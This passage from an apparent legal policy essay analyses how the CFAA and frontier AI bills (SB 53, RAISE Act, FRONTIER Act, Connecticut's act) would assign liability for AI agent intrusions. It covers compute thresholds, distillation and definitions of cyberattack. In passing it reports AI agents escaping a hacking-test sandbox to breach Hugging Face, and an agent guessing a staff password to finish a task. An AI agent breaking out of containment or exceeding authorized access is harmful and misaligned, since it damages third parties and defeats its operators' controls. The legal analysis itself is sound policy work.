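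The outcome would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were "reasonable", which a jury would consider only after they had failed. OpenAI could say that its sandbox had a single link to the outside. A prosecutor could answer that OpenAI put one piece of third-party software between the internet and models it was testing for their skill at breaking software. If jurors went by what other companies do, they could excuse a weak practice because the whole industry shared it. If they weighed the burden of a better precaution against the likely harm, as courts often do in negligence cases, they would need to know whether the test could have run without any outside link.

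Courts have upheld criminal laws that use words like "reasonable", so the offence would probably survive a vagueness challenge. But a developer still couldn't tell in advance which precautions would be enough. Congress could instead specify some minimum precautions, as the AI Kill Switch Act would for shutting down a model, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

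In the meantime, Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision about safeguards, including who approved it and which risks they considered. They think a company can use such a record to defend itself against a charge of recklessness. But the record could also prove that the company knew what might go wrong.

Both offences would carry civil as well as criminal liability, which repeats one of the CFAA's oldest problems. The first rulings on "reasonable safeguards" might well come from lawsuits by hacked companies against rich AI developers, and those rulings would probably apply in prosecutions too unless Congress separated the civil and criminal standards. State attorneys general could also bring cases, so dozens of offices would have their own ideas of what is reasonable.

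### Four defendants

A laboratory whose agents escape from a hacking test has a good defence today, because it did not intend the access. Under the bill it would be both operator and developer, and it plainly knew that the agents could hack, since the test measured that ability. Turning off the models' refusals should not count against it, because a test of what a model can do has to remove them. Its safeguards would have to be the measures that confine the agents to the test, and the law should say so. Otherwise the law would punish laboratories that check for dangerous abilities more readily than those that skip the check. If an outside evaluator had set up the test, as in Meta's case, a court would also have to decide which company operated the agents.

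Suppose a furniture retailer asks an agent to collect a supplier's wholesale prices, and the agent gets them by guessing a staff password. By the reasoning in *Perplexity*, the retailer may be the one who accessed the supplier's computer, but she probably hasn't violated the CFAA because she didn't intend that entry. She probably hasn't committed the operator offence either, unless she had some warning. If the agent's log shows the guessed password and she gives the agent the same task next week, she is much more likely to be liable under both laws. Repetition is better evidence here than in Kajunju's example because the agent, the task and the person are all the same.

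The retailer is less clearly the "operator". She chose the task, but an AI company may run the agent on its own servers and be the only one that can see what the agent is doing or stop it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customised the agent and the user who gave it the task among those who might share the blame. A definition of "operator" based on control would put more of the blame on whoever could have stopped the agent.

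Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and a stranger removes its refusals and uses it to rob a bank's customers. The developer has not accessed the bank's computers and is very unlikely to have violated the CFAA, but the bill could make it liable. The developer knew that the model could hack and that users can remove refusals. It also can't monitor or switch off copies on other people's machines. A jury might decide that training the model to refuse was reasonable, even though it stopped nobody. Or it might decide that no safeguard was good enough, in which case the developer could have avoided liability only by not publishing the model.

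That would settle one of the largest disputes in AI policy by accident. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defence and transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks these models are more likely to do the opposite. If Congress decides to restrict them, it should do so openly. The law might also fail to cover them at all, because a published model becomes an agent only when somebody connects it to tools, and that person, rather than the model's publisher, might count as the "developer".

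The last defendant sells agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. With the client's consent, the access is authorized. Under the bill, much would depend on how the duty is worded. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, describes a duty to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which would make this product worse at its job. 葉 describes a duty to guard against hacking, which the company could meet by checking that a client controls the systems it wants tested and confining the agent to those systems.

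Even the second version works only if "hacking" excludes attacks that the owner has agreed to, so it still depends on "authorization", which the CFAA doesn't define. Courts have not settled whether a written ban can make access unauthorized when no technical barrier enforces it. A developer could therefore have to build safeguards against entries that may turn out to be legal, and face prosecution if it misjudged which entries were illegal.

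### Prison, negligence and strict liability

Supporters of the bill argue that the company that builds an agent is in the best position to control it. Hawley compared agents to other products and told the hearing that if one crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and no chance to ask for better precautions. The threat of prison might also influence executives whose companies could easily pay a fine. There is some precedent for holding executives criminally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld a supermarket executive's misdemeanour conviction over food that rats had contaminated in a company warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent it.

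Republican senators at the hearing objected to the bill because they worried about falling behind China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when creators "are liable for what they build and generate". Hawley's view is similar, but he and Bessent disagree about whether the law already makes creators liable. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston whom Stanciuc quotes, warns that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. He seems to be right about criminal law. Bessent's position is more plausible for civil suits, where much depends on how state courts treat financial losses.

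Bailey doubts that even amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. A special rule for agents would treat a laboratory whose AI escaped more harshly than a researcher whose handwritten worm escaped, even if both were equally careless. Congress could avoid that by creating a general offence of carelessly releasing software that breaks into computers, but that offence would cover many ordinary programmers.

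A separate objection concerns the punishment. In an online discussion titled *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one commenter accepts that a dog's owner should pay when it bites someone, but calls it "deranged" to treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. This objection is weaker against the operator offence than against a law with no fault requirement, because an owner who knowingly lets a vicious dog loose may deserve punishment. It is a good argument against imprisoning a developer who merely should have known.

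Criminal liability for negligence could also discourage companies from looking for their own mistakes. Anthropic found its three intrusions by searching old test records, and two of the victims might never have learned what happened otherwise. Under the bill, the same search could produce evidence for prosecutors. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force has told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it won't tolerate delay. But Ohm told the hearing that existing law does not require companies to report that someone has hacked or misused their most advanced models. A legal duty to report, with limits on the use of the reports in criminal cases, would give companies less reason to stay silent.

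Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act avoids the word "reasonable". *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. This strict liability standard has an advantage over the Hawley–Murphy standard in a civil suit. Hugging Face would not have to persuade a jury that OpenAI's sandbox was badly designed, and OpenAI would have a reason to keep spending on containment until the next precaution would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

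Ohm also favours strict liability, but LaCasse reports that he recommended it for serious physical injury and death, with a separate right to sue under the CFAA for damage and loss from an agent's attack. His narrower version would be easier on a university that publishes a model and could not pay for every break-in that strangers commit with it. Congress would still have to decide what a company like Hugging Face, which suffered no physical injury, must prove to win such a suit.

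## Which models and developers a law covers

A law that makes AI developers liable has to define "developer", and a very broad definition would treat a student who trains a spam filter the same as a company whose model can break into banks' computers. Legislators writing safety rules for the most capable models have mostly set a threshold based on the amount of computing used in training. Congress did almost the opposite in the CFAA when it left "authorization" undefined. A numerical threshold gives much clearer notice than an undefined word, but it can go out of date, and it may miss some dangerous models from the start.

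### Ways to draw the line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But it measures the resources used to train a model, not what the model can do. A cost threshold measures the same resources in dollars. A revenue threshold is based on the company's size instead, and exempts small firms that would struggle to pay for compliance.

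A law could also cover any model that reaches a certain score on tests of, for example, hacking skill. This criterion is closest to what legislators worry about, but the developer learns the score only after training, and the score depends on how hard the testers try. Alternatively, an official could designate particular models. A company whose model is designated then knows that the law covers it, but its competitors have to guess whether their models will be designated next.

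California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has sensible criteria for comparing these options. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how complex it is to determine whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can check that determination. Compute does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third, because many companies do not publish their compute figures. Revenue is simple and often public, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous a company's models are.

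### The numbers in each law

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, dropped the cost test and covers any foundation model whose training took computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with revenue above a threshold that legislators raised from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025).

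New York's RAISE Act also began with a $100 million cost test. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed negotiated amendments the following March, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California's definition of covered models. Illinois took much the same approach in SB 315, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

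The EU AI Act's threshold is lower and creates only a presumption. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which bring extra duties because of systemic risk. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as test results and the number of users. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the indicative test for whether a model is general-purpose is training with more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate text, speech, images or video.

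In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a broad draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. They later moved its frontier provisions into a separate bill, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), keeps the 10^26 threshold and sorts companies by both revenue and spending. These numbers may change, because Trahan announced a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also uses 10^26.

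| Law or bill | Models covered | What triggers heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | No higher tier |
| SB 53 | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates |
| RAISE Act, as amended | As in SB 53 | Over $500 million annual revenue |
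| Illinois SB 315 | Closely follows SB 53 | Closely follows SB 53 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | Over 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Foundation models over 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, more than $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development; a top tier starts at $5 billion and $10 billion |

A laboratory that has spent two billion dollars on training but sold nothing would not be "large" in California, because it has no revenue. The FRONTIER Act also has a spending test, but the bill's heavier duties apply only to companies that meet both the spending and revenue tests, so the laboratory would escape those too. Replacing "both" with "either" would cover the laboratory, but also companies with modest spending and large sales. Dropping the revenue test would cover the laboratory without adding those companies.

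### A worked estimate

Engineers usually estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computers perform about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

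6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta's model took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold but only 38 per cent of the American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to exceed the American threshold.

A larger model can take less compute to train than a smaller one, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction goes into the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion for each token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^24 operations to train. It has more than twice as many parameters as Llama but falls below both thresholds.

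### Fine-tuned models

Suppose a start-up downloads an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, then uses another 10^22 to fine-tune it (train it further) for legal work. The new model exceeds the American threshold because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the original training run as well as later fine-tuning.

Whether the start-up is a "frontier developer" is a separate question. Under California's SB 53 it clearly is not, because the law requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold, and the start-up has used less than a thousandth of that. The FRONTIER Act omits those words and covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power that meets the technical specifications". A court could take that to mean the start-up's own computing or the model's total. On the second reading, a firm with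 five employees would have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. The first reading seems more natural, but courts spent two decades arguing over the word "so" in the CFAA, and Congress could avoid a similar dispute by copying California's clause.

The definition is also partly circular. It counts computing for any "substantial modification" of an earlier model, but the bill defines a substantial modification as a change to a *frontier* model. A developer can't use the bill's definition of a modification to work out whether its model has become a frontier model.

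Under the EU guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing that the original took. For Llama 3.1, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. This threshold protects the start-up, but like every compute test, it measures how much someone changed a model, not what the change did. Removing a model's refusals can take very little computing and make the model far more useful to a burglar or a hacker than months of legal training would. Legislators probably shouldn't lower the threshold to catch such changes, since that would also cover thousands of harmless ones. They would do better to target people who remove refusals in order to commit a crime.

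### Models distilled from larger ones

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and the student has 30 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 2 per cent of the American threshold, even if the student has picked up many of the teacher's skills.

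SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would probably not count the teacher's training. They count computing that a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", and the student is a new model rather than an altered version of the teacher. The result could differ in the EU, because Recital 111 of the AI Act counts generating synthetic data as part of training. If a teacher with 500 billion parameters wrote all of the student's training text, writing it would take about 10^25 operations (two per parameter per token), which would put the student over the EU threshold.

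New York legislators had noticed the problem. Before the amendment, an alternative branch of the RAISE Act's definition covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost above $5 million, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. Even this might have missed the student model, which would cost $1.8 million to train at an illustrative price of one dollar per 10^18 operations. The amended Act follows California's definition, which has no distillation clause.

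The FRONTIER Act mentions distillation in its emergency powers. If the Secretary of Commerce suspends or restricts a dangerous model, the order normally extends to versions that have been fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It also extends to later models trained "in substantial part" on the restricted model's outputs, but not to models trained on those outputs before the order. The order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act in concert with them, so an unconnected person who had already downloaded the model could keep modifying it.

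### Extra computing at the time of use

A model can often do better on a hard problem if it reasons for longer, tries many approaches or works as one of a team of agents. None of the thresholds count the computing this uses, because they cover only training. That includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers adjust it according to the results.

These uses take little computation compared with training. Generating a billion tokens with Llama 3.1 takes about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/40,000 of the number used to train it. An attacker could therefore buy a great many attempts to break into a network without coming near any legal threshold.

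Counting the computing used to run a model toward the threshold would be a mistake. A popular homework helper might use more computing in a month than a hacking agent uses in a year, and a developer could not know the total before release. If legislators are worried about what a model can do when it runs for longer, they can require developers to test it under those conditions. The threshold would then determine which developers have to test, and the tests would account for the extra computing.

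### A small model built for hacking

Suppose a criminal group trains a model with seven billion parameters on two trillion tokens of computer code, security manuals and descriptions of software flaws. The training takes 8.4 × 10^22 operations, which is less than a thousandth of the American threshold and just below the threshold of 10^23 in the EU guidelines.

Lowering the American compute threshold would not be enough to cover a model designed for hacking and little else, because these laws cover only *foundation* models. Such a model isn't "designed for generality of output", so it would fall outside SB 53 even if training it had taken 10^27 operations. The EU couldn't use its power to designate models either, since that power applies only to general-purpose ones.

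Newsom raised a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that a law focused on the largest models could give people a false sense of security. The Legislature partly agreed in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that further legislation might then be needed, but it kept the high threshold.

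President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a separate threshold for specialised models. Developers had to report ordinary models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This method would work less well for hacking models, because biological sequences are easy to recognise, while a hacking model may be trained on much the same code as a programming assistant. A law could use a capability test instead, but the criminals in this example would be very unlikely to submit their model for testing. The CFAA already covers them once they break in, because they do so intentionally. A frontier safety law is poorly suited to stopping them, and legislators should judge its threshold by whether it identifies the companies that can build the most capable general models.

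### Numbers against standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive safely. The 10^26 threshold is a rule. A standard might cover "any model that could materially assist a serious cyberattack".

The standard would cover the small hacking model and the model distilled from another, and it wouldn't need rewriting when training methods change. But a developer could not know before training whether the standard would apply to its model, and an enforcer could decide after an incident that the model had obviously been covered. The CFAA gives reason to worry about this, because its term "authorization" works like a standard, and people learned what it meant only when a court ruled on their case.

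The CFAA's drafters also tried being specific, by excluding "an automated typewriter or typesetter" and a portable hand-held calculator from the definition of "computer". This presumably seemed helpful in the 1980s. In 2011 the Eighth Circuit held in *United States v. Kramer* that a basic mobile phone was a computer. By then the exclusion had little practical use, while the general words around it covered devices Congress had not foreseen.

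People often cite that history as an argument for technology neutrality, the idea that a law should describe conduct or harm without being tied to a particular technology. A compute threshold is not neutral, since it rests on the assumption that capability comes mainly from large training runs. Neutrality is valuable in a criminal law that binds everyone. It matters less in deciding which companies must file safety reports, because mistakes there do less harm and are easier to correct.

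The FRONTIER Act uses numbers to decide which companies it covers and a standard to govern how the top tier must behave. Independent reviewers check whether a company's precautions are adequate for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is so loose that two competent reviewers could easily disagree about it. But the companies know it applies to them and can argue with a regulator before anything goes wrong, while the computer user who broke a website's terms had neither advantage. Using numbers to decide who is covered and a standard to decide what they must do seems better than the reverse.

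### Creeping scope and "protected computer"

A law with a fixed threshold can still cover more models over time. The CFAA's term "protected computer" came to cover more machines partly because almost every machine went online. Similarly, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that more models will cross 10^26 as computing gets cheaper. If a run of that size costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years, it will cost about $3 million in ten years. A university or a medium-sized software company might then be a frontier developer.

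SB 1047's cost test would have limited this automatically. If the price of computing halved, a run of 10^26 operations that had cost $100 million would cost $50 million and no longer be covered, so a model would need twice as much computing to stay covered. The disadvantage is that the excluded model would be just as capable as before. A cost test keeps a law focused on the biggest spenders, so it works much better for sparing small companies than for covering every model above a certain level of danger.

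Gradual expansion in coverage would also do less damage here than it did under the CFAA. A company that exceeds SB 53's compute threshold but not its revenue threshold mostly has to publish basic information, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whereas someone newly covered by the CFAA could face prison. Covering too few models may be the worse mistake, because better training methods may produce dangerous models using far fewer than 10^26 operations, and a fixed threshold would miss them.

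### Who moves the line

Legislators can give an agency the job of updating the number. Under SB 1047, a California agency would have issued new regulations every year from 2027, subject to approval by a new board. Under the more cautious SB 53, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and makes recommendations, with its first report due on January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that only the Legislature can adopt them. This keeps the decision with elected politicians, who may fail to act, as Congress did during the CFAA's circuit split.

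The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. This is good protection against gradual expansion of the law's coverage, but it fits poorly with the bill's requirement that the official set each threshold to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. If more efficient algorithms make a model at 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the right response is to lower the compute threshold, which the official would have no power to do.

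The bill's notice provisions are better. A change to the thresholds would take effect at least 180 days after publication and apply only to later obligations. The official would have to review the thresholds every two years and publish the reasons. Congress could keep these protections, allow the thresholds to be lowered within a set range, and require a vote to go below it.

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators than a review does, because the law lapses if they do nothing. An expiry date would have forced Congress to revisit the CFAA's definitions. But it also gives opponents an easy way to end a law they could not repeal, and safety duties might disappear just as models became more dangerous. It would be safer to apply the expiry date only to the numerical threshold and keep the old threshold in force until it is replaced.

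### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state laws

Federal preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws. The June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill has no time limit. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws that do not target AI developers.

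The bill doesn't define "new". It might mean obligations created after the federal Act, in which case SB 53 would survive. Or it might mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, in which case California could keep any obligations that matched them. The word "enforce" suggests that existing laws are at risk, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. But a sponsor's summary is not part of the statute, and the Senate report on the 1986 anti-hacking bill shows that such documents may do little to settle what a law means.

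The bill's duties apply to frontier models, but its ban on state incident-reporting rules refers to "an AI model" and has no compute threshold. If California wanted developers of smaller models to report break-ins by their agents, the federal Act would probably stop the state from requiring those reports, even though the Act would not require them itself. Each time the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold for frontier models, more companies could be left without a federal or state duty to report.

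Supporters want one national standard instead of what Representative Scott Peters, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, calls "a fifty-state patchwork". The CFAA's circuit split is some evidence for this view. But California, New York and Illinois already largely agree on which models to cover, so the patchwork argument is weaker here than it would be for their laws' other provisions. The Institute for Law & AI opposed the June draft as written but supported a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Congress could narrow the July bill by naming the state laws it would displace and limiting the ban to models that the federal Act regulates.

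## How AI laws define cyberattack and catastrophic harm

State AI laws identify the dangers a covered developer must plan for by defining a very large harm, which most of them call a "catastrophic risk", and listing a cyberattack among its possible causes. A developer violates these laws by, for example, failing to publish a safety framework or report an incident; breaking into a computer does not violate them. But the definitions shape what developers guard against, and so perhaps which requests from security researchers their models refuse.

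### The operative words

Two pending bills cover cyberattacks in broad terms. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) includes in its list of "critical risk" incidents "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". Illinois HB 3506 now has almost the same words. The version Representative Daniel Didech filed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, listed only "a cyber-attack". His *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025) added that a model must have conducted or assisted the attack. This narrowed the bill slightly, but it also treated any help from a model the same as an attack the model carries out itself. A committee approved the amended bill seven to four, and it has been back in the House Rules Committee since April 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025) status page.

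The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model engages in it "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The same condition applies to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A model can also create a catastrophic risk by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Illinois SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats this definition almost word for word, and neither law defines "cyberattack". New York adopted the same definition when it amended the RAISE Act, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)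 describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, so a flaw in their shared wording matters well beyond these states.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) keeps California's condition about human oversight and adds a two-part definition of cyberattack. An attacker must access a computer, network or stored information "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", and must also impair the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system.

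disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) compares these measures and recommends Connecticut's wording to other legislatures, because a test that the owner has authorized is then not a cyberattack. The group, which campaigns for policies that let researchers report flaws safely, also lists Connecticut among the states that require a safety framework. But the definition applies only within one section of the Act, and that section's duties protect employees who report dangers. The fine for violating them is at most $1,000. Connecticut has therefore tried out its definition where little depends on it.

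### Thresholds and causal words

| Measure | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Required link to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668 (bill) | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Its activities "will result in" the harm |
| Illinois HB 3506 (bill) | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | Its activities "will result in" the harm |
| California SB 53, Illinois SB 315, New York RAISE Act | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Its activities "will materially contribute to" the harm |
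| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Its activities "will materially contribute to" the harm |

Either the casualties or the damage is enough to count as catastrophic harm. According to disclose.io, a New Jersey bill sets its threshold at 25 deaths and does not mention cyberattacks. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that an earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people.

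The difference between 50 and 100 casualties probably has little effect on a company's planning, since a model that could help injure 60 people in an attack on a water supply could usually help injure 110. It matters more for reporting, because California requires a report when harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which depends on actual casualties and costs. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently came nowhere near either figure. OpenAI might still have had to report it under another provision, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. But that provision requires a materially increased catastrophic risk and does not apply during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

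SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". In ordinary legal usage, a contribution is material if it makes a real difference, even if it is not the main cause. If an AI agent breaks into a water company's systems and poisons 60 people, the agent's developer may have contributed materially even if the company had ignored warnings about its passwords.

"Will result in" suggests a closer connection, and the Illinois bill adds a test for harm that another person inflicts, which counts only if the developer made it "substantially easier or more likely". The bill sets no baseline for that comparison. A capable model makes hacking much easier than it would be without AI, but perhaps no easier than it would be with a competitor's model. California deals with part of this problem by excluding information that is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't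 excuse its chatbot's answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot would have given the same one.

Michigan's bill has nearly the same test in a different place. In Illinois the test limits the whole definition, while in Michigan it appears as a fourth item in the list of incidents. The word "only" suggests that the test limits the other items, but the test's position suggests that it adds to them. Moving one sentence would resolve this ambiguity. If the test is an addition, an assisted cyberattack could count as an incident even when the model made the attack barely easier.

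The damage threshold has gaps too. In California, the $1 billion in damage must come from "a single incident". An agent that took $1 million from each of 2,000 businesses would do $2 billion of damage, but a court might count that as 2,000 incidents. The damage must also be to "property", which includes intangible property, but it is unclear whether that covers the income a hospital loses while its computers are down. Connecticut excludes equity, so a fall in a company's share price doesn't count there.

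### A tester, a scanner and a criminal

Suppose a power company hires a security firm to look for ways into its control systems. In one case, a human tester directs a model and approves each step. In a second, the firm starts an autonomous scanner and reads its results the next morning. In a third, a criminal with no contract uses the same model against the same company. Ordinary tests fall far below the thresholds, as disclose.io accepts, so assume that any of the three could cause a blackout costing more than $1 billion.

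| Case | Michigan HB 4668 and Illinois HB 3506 | California, Illinois SB 315 and New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester directs the model under the contract | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Scanner works alone under the same contract | Probably covered | Unclear | Not covered if it stays within the contract |
| Criminal directs the model step by step | Covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
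| Criminal starts the model and leaves it to work | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The Michigan formula does not distinguish a security tester from a criminal, because a model assists both. A developer could argue that "cyberattack" implies hostility and so excludes a test the client has paid for. That is a natural reading, but security professionals also talk about "attacking" a client's systems, and the bill does not settle the question.

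California's formula leaves out the human tester, which disclose.io counts in its favour, but it leaves out the criminal for the same reason. A criminal who reads each result and chooses the next target is providing plenty of human oversight. The word "meaningful" more naturally describes how closely someone supervises than whether he means well, though a prosecutor might argue that a criminal's supervision doesn't qualify. California's legislators did have malicious use in mind, since their findings mention both "malicious uses and malfunctions" and AI-enabled hacking. They also knew how to cover help given to a human, because they did so in the part of the definition about weapons, but for cyberattacks they covered only models acting alone.

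The scanner is a harder case. disclose.io thinks the scanner has no meaningful oversight while it runs, so only the damage threshold keeps it out of California's definition. That may be too pessimistic. If the firm chose the targets, limited the methods and could stop the scanner at any time, a court could find meaningful supervision even though nobody approved each step. Meaningful supervision would be much harder to argue if nobody at the firm was watching the scanner.

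Connecticut's definition distinguishes the scanner from a criminal's autonomous attack because only the scanner has permission. Its condition about human oversight, however, excludes a criminal who directs the model himself. None of the definitions covers both criminals while excluding both authorized tests. Michigan's phrase "conducted by or assisted by" would do so if Michigan also required that the access be unauthorized.

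Connecticut's second element causes a different problem, because copying a file does not usually impair its integrity or availability. An agent that silently copied the medical records of 100 million people might therefore not have committed a "cyberattack". Its conduct could still count if a human doing the same would commit theft, but Congress passed the CFAA partly because theft law dealt poorly with copied data. The attack on Hugging Face may also fall outside the definition. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* reports that the agents reached internal datasets and credentials, and that Hugging Face found no evidence that they altered its public models or datasets.

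### Does Connecticut import the old dispute?

Connecticut's phrase "exceeds granted authorization" closely resembles the CFAA's "exceeds authorized access", and the state's definition may be even more open to a broad reading. Justice Barrett's narrow reading in *Van Buren* depended on Congress's definition of the federal phrase, but Connecticut's legislature left its own phrase undefined. Lawyers could also use the words "in a manner" to argue about how, when and why someone used their permission. *Van Buren* interprets only the federal Act, so Connecticut's courts could read their own law differently.

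Suppose the power company's contract allows testing only between midnight and 4 a.m., but the scanner is still running at 4:10 and crashes a server. It has arguably accessed the server in a manner that exceeds the permission granted, and it has impaired the server's availability. A shopping agent could raise the same issue if it overloads the site of a store whose terms ban bots. Connecticut has not settled whether written terms alone make access unauthorized, the question footnote 8 of *Van Buren* left open.

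For now this does little harm. An employee who checks sports scores at work impairs nothing, and even a crashed server is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. The danger is that legislators will reuse the definition in a law with heavier consequences, much as Congress stretched the CFAA's 1986 wording to cover almost every computer. A legislature that wants Connecticut's distinction without the dispute could write:

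> "Cyberattack" means conduct that a foundation model carries out or materially assists and that, without the consent of whoever controls a computer, (1) gets past a technical barrier, including by using another person's password, and copies, alters or deletes data on the computer; or (2) disables the computer or makes it unavailable to its users. Agreeing to a test of a computer is consent, even if the tester breaks a condition about time, purpose or method, unless the tester intends to cause harm. Breaking a contract, a website's terms or a workplace policy does not by itself show a lack of consent.

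This version covers the criminal, whether or not he supervises the model, and someone who only copies data, but not the tester or the scanner. If a scan runs ten minutes late, the client can sue for breach of contract, but the scan is not a cyberattack. The firm does lack consent, however, if it moves on to a computer the client never agreed to have tested.

The draft definition does not cover an employee who uses her own password to copy files for a competitor, and neither does the CFAA under its narrow reading. That gap seems acceptable in a law about catastrophic AI risks, since trade secret and contract law still apply to her. People could also dispute what "materially assists" covers, so a legislature should keep California's exclusion for publicly available information. A criminal law would need to add a requirement that a person intended the damage, because an agent that crashed a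 website by accident would satisfy the definition as it stands.

### What counts as losing control

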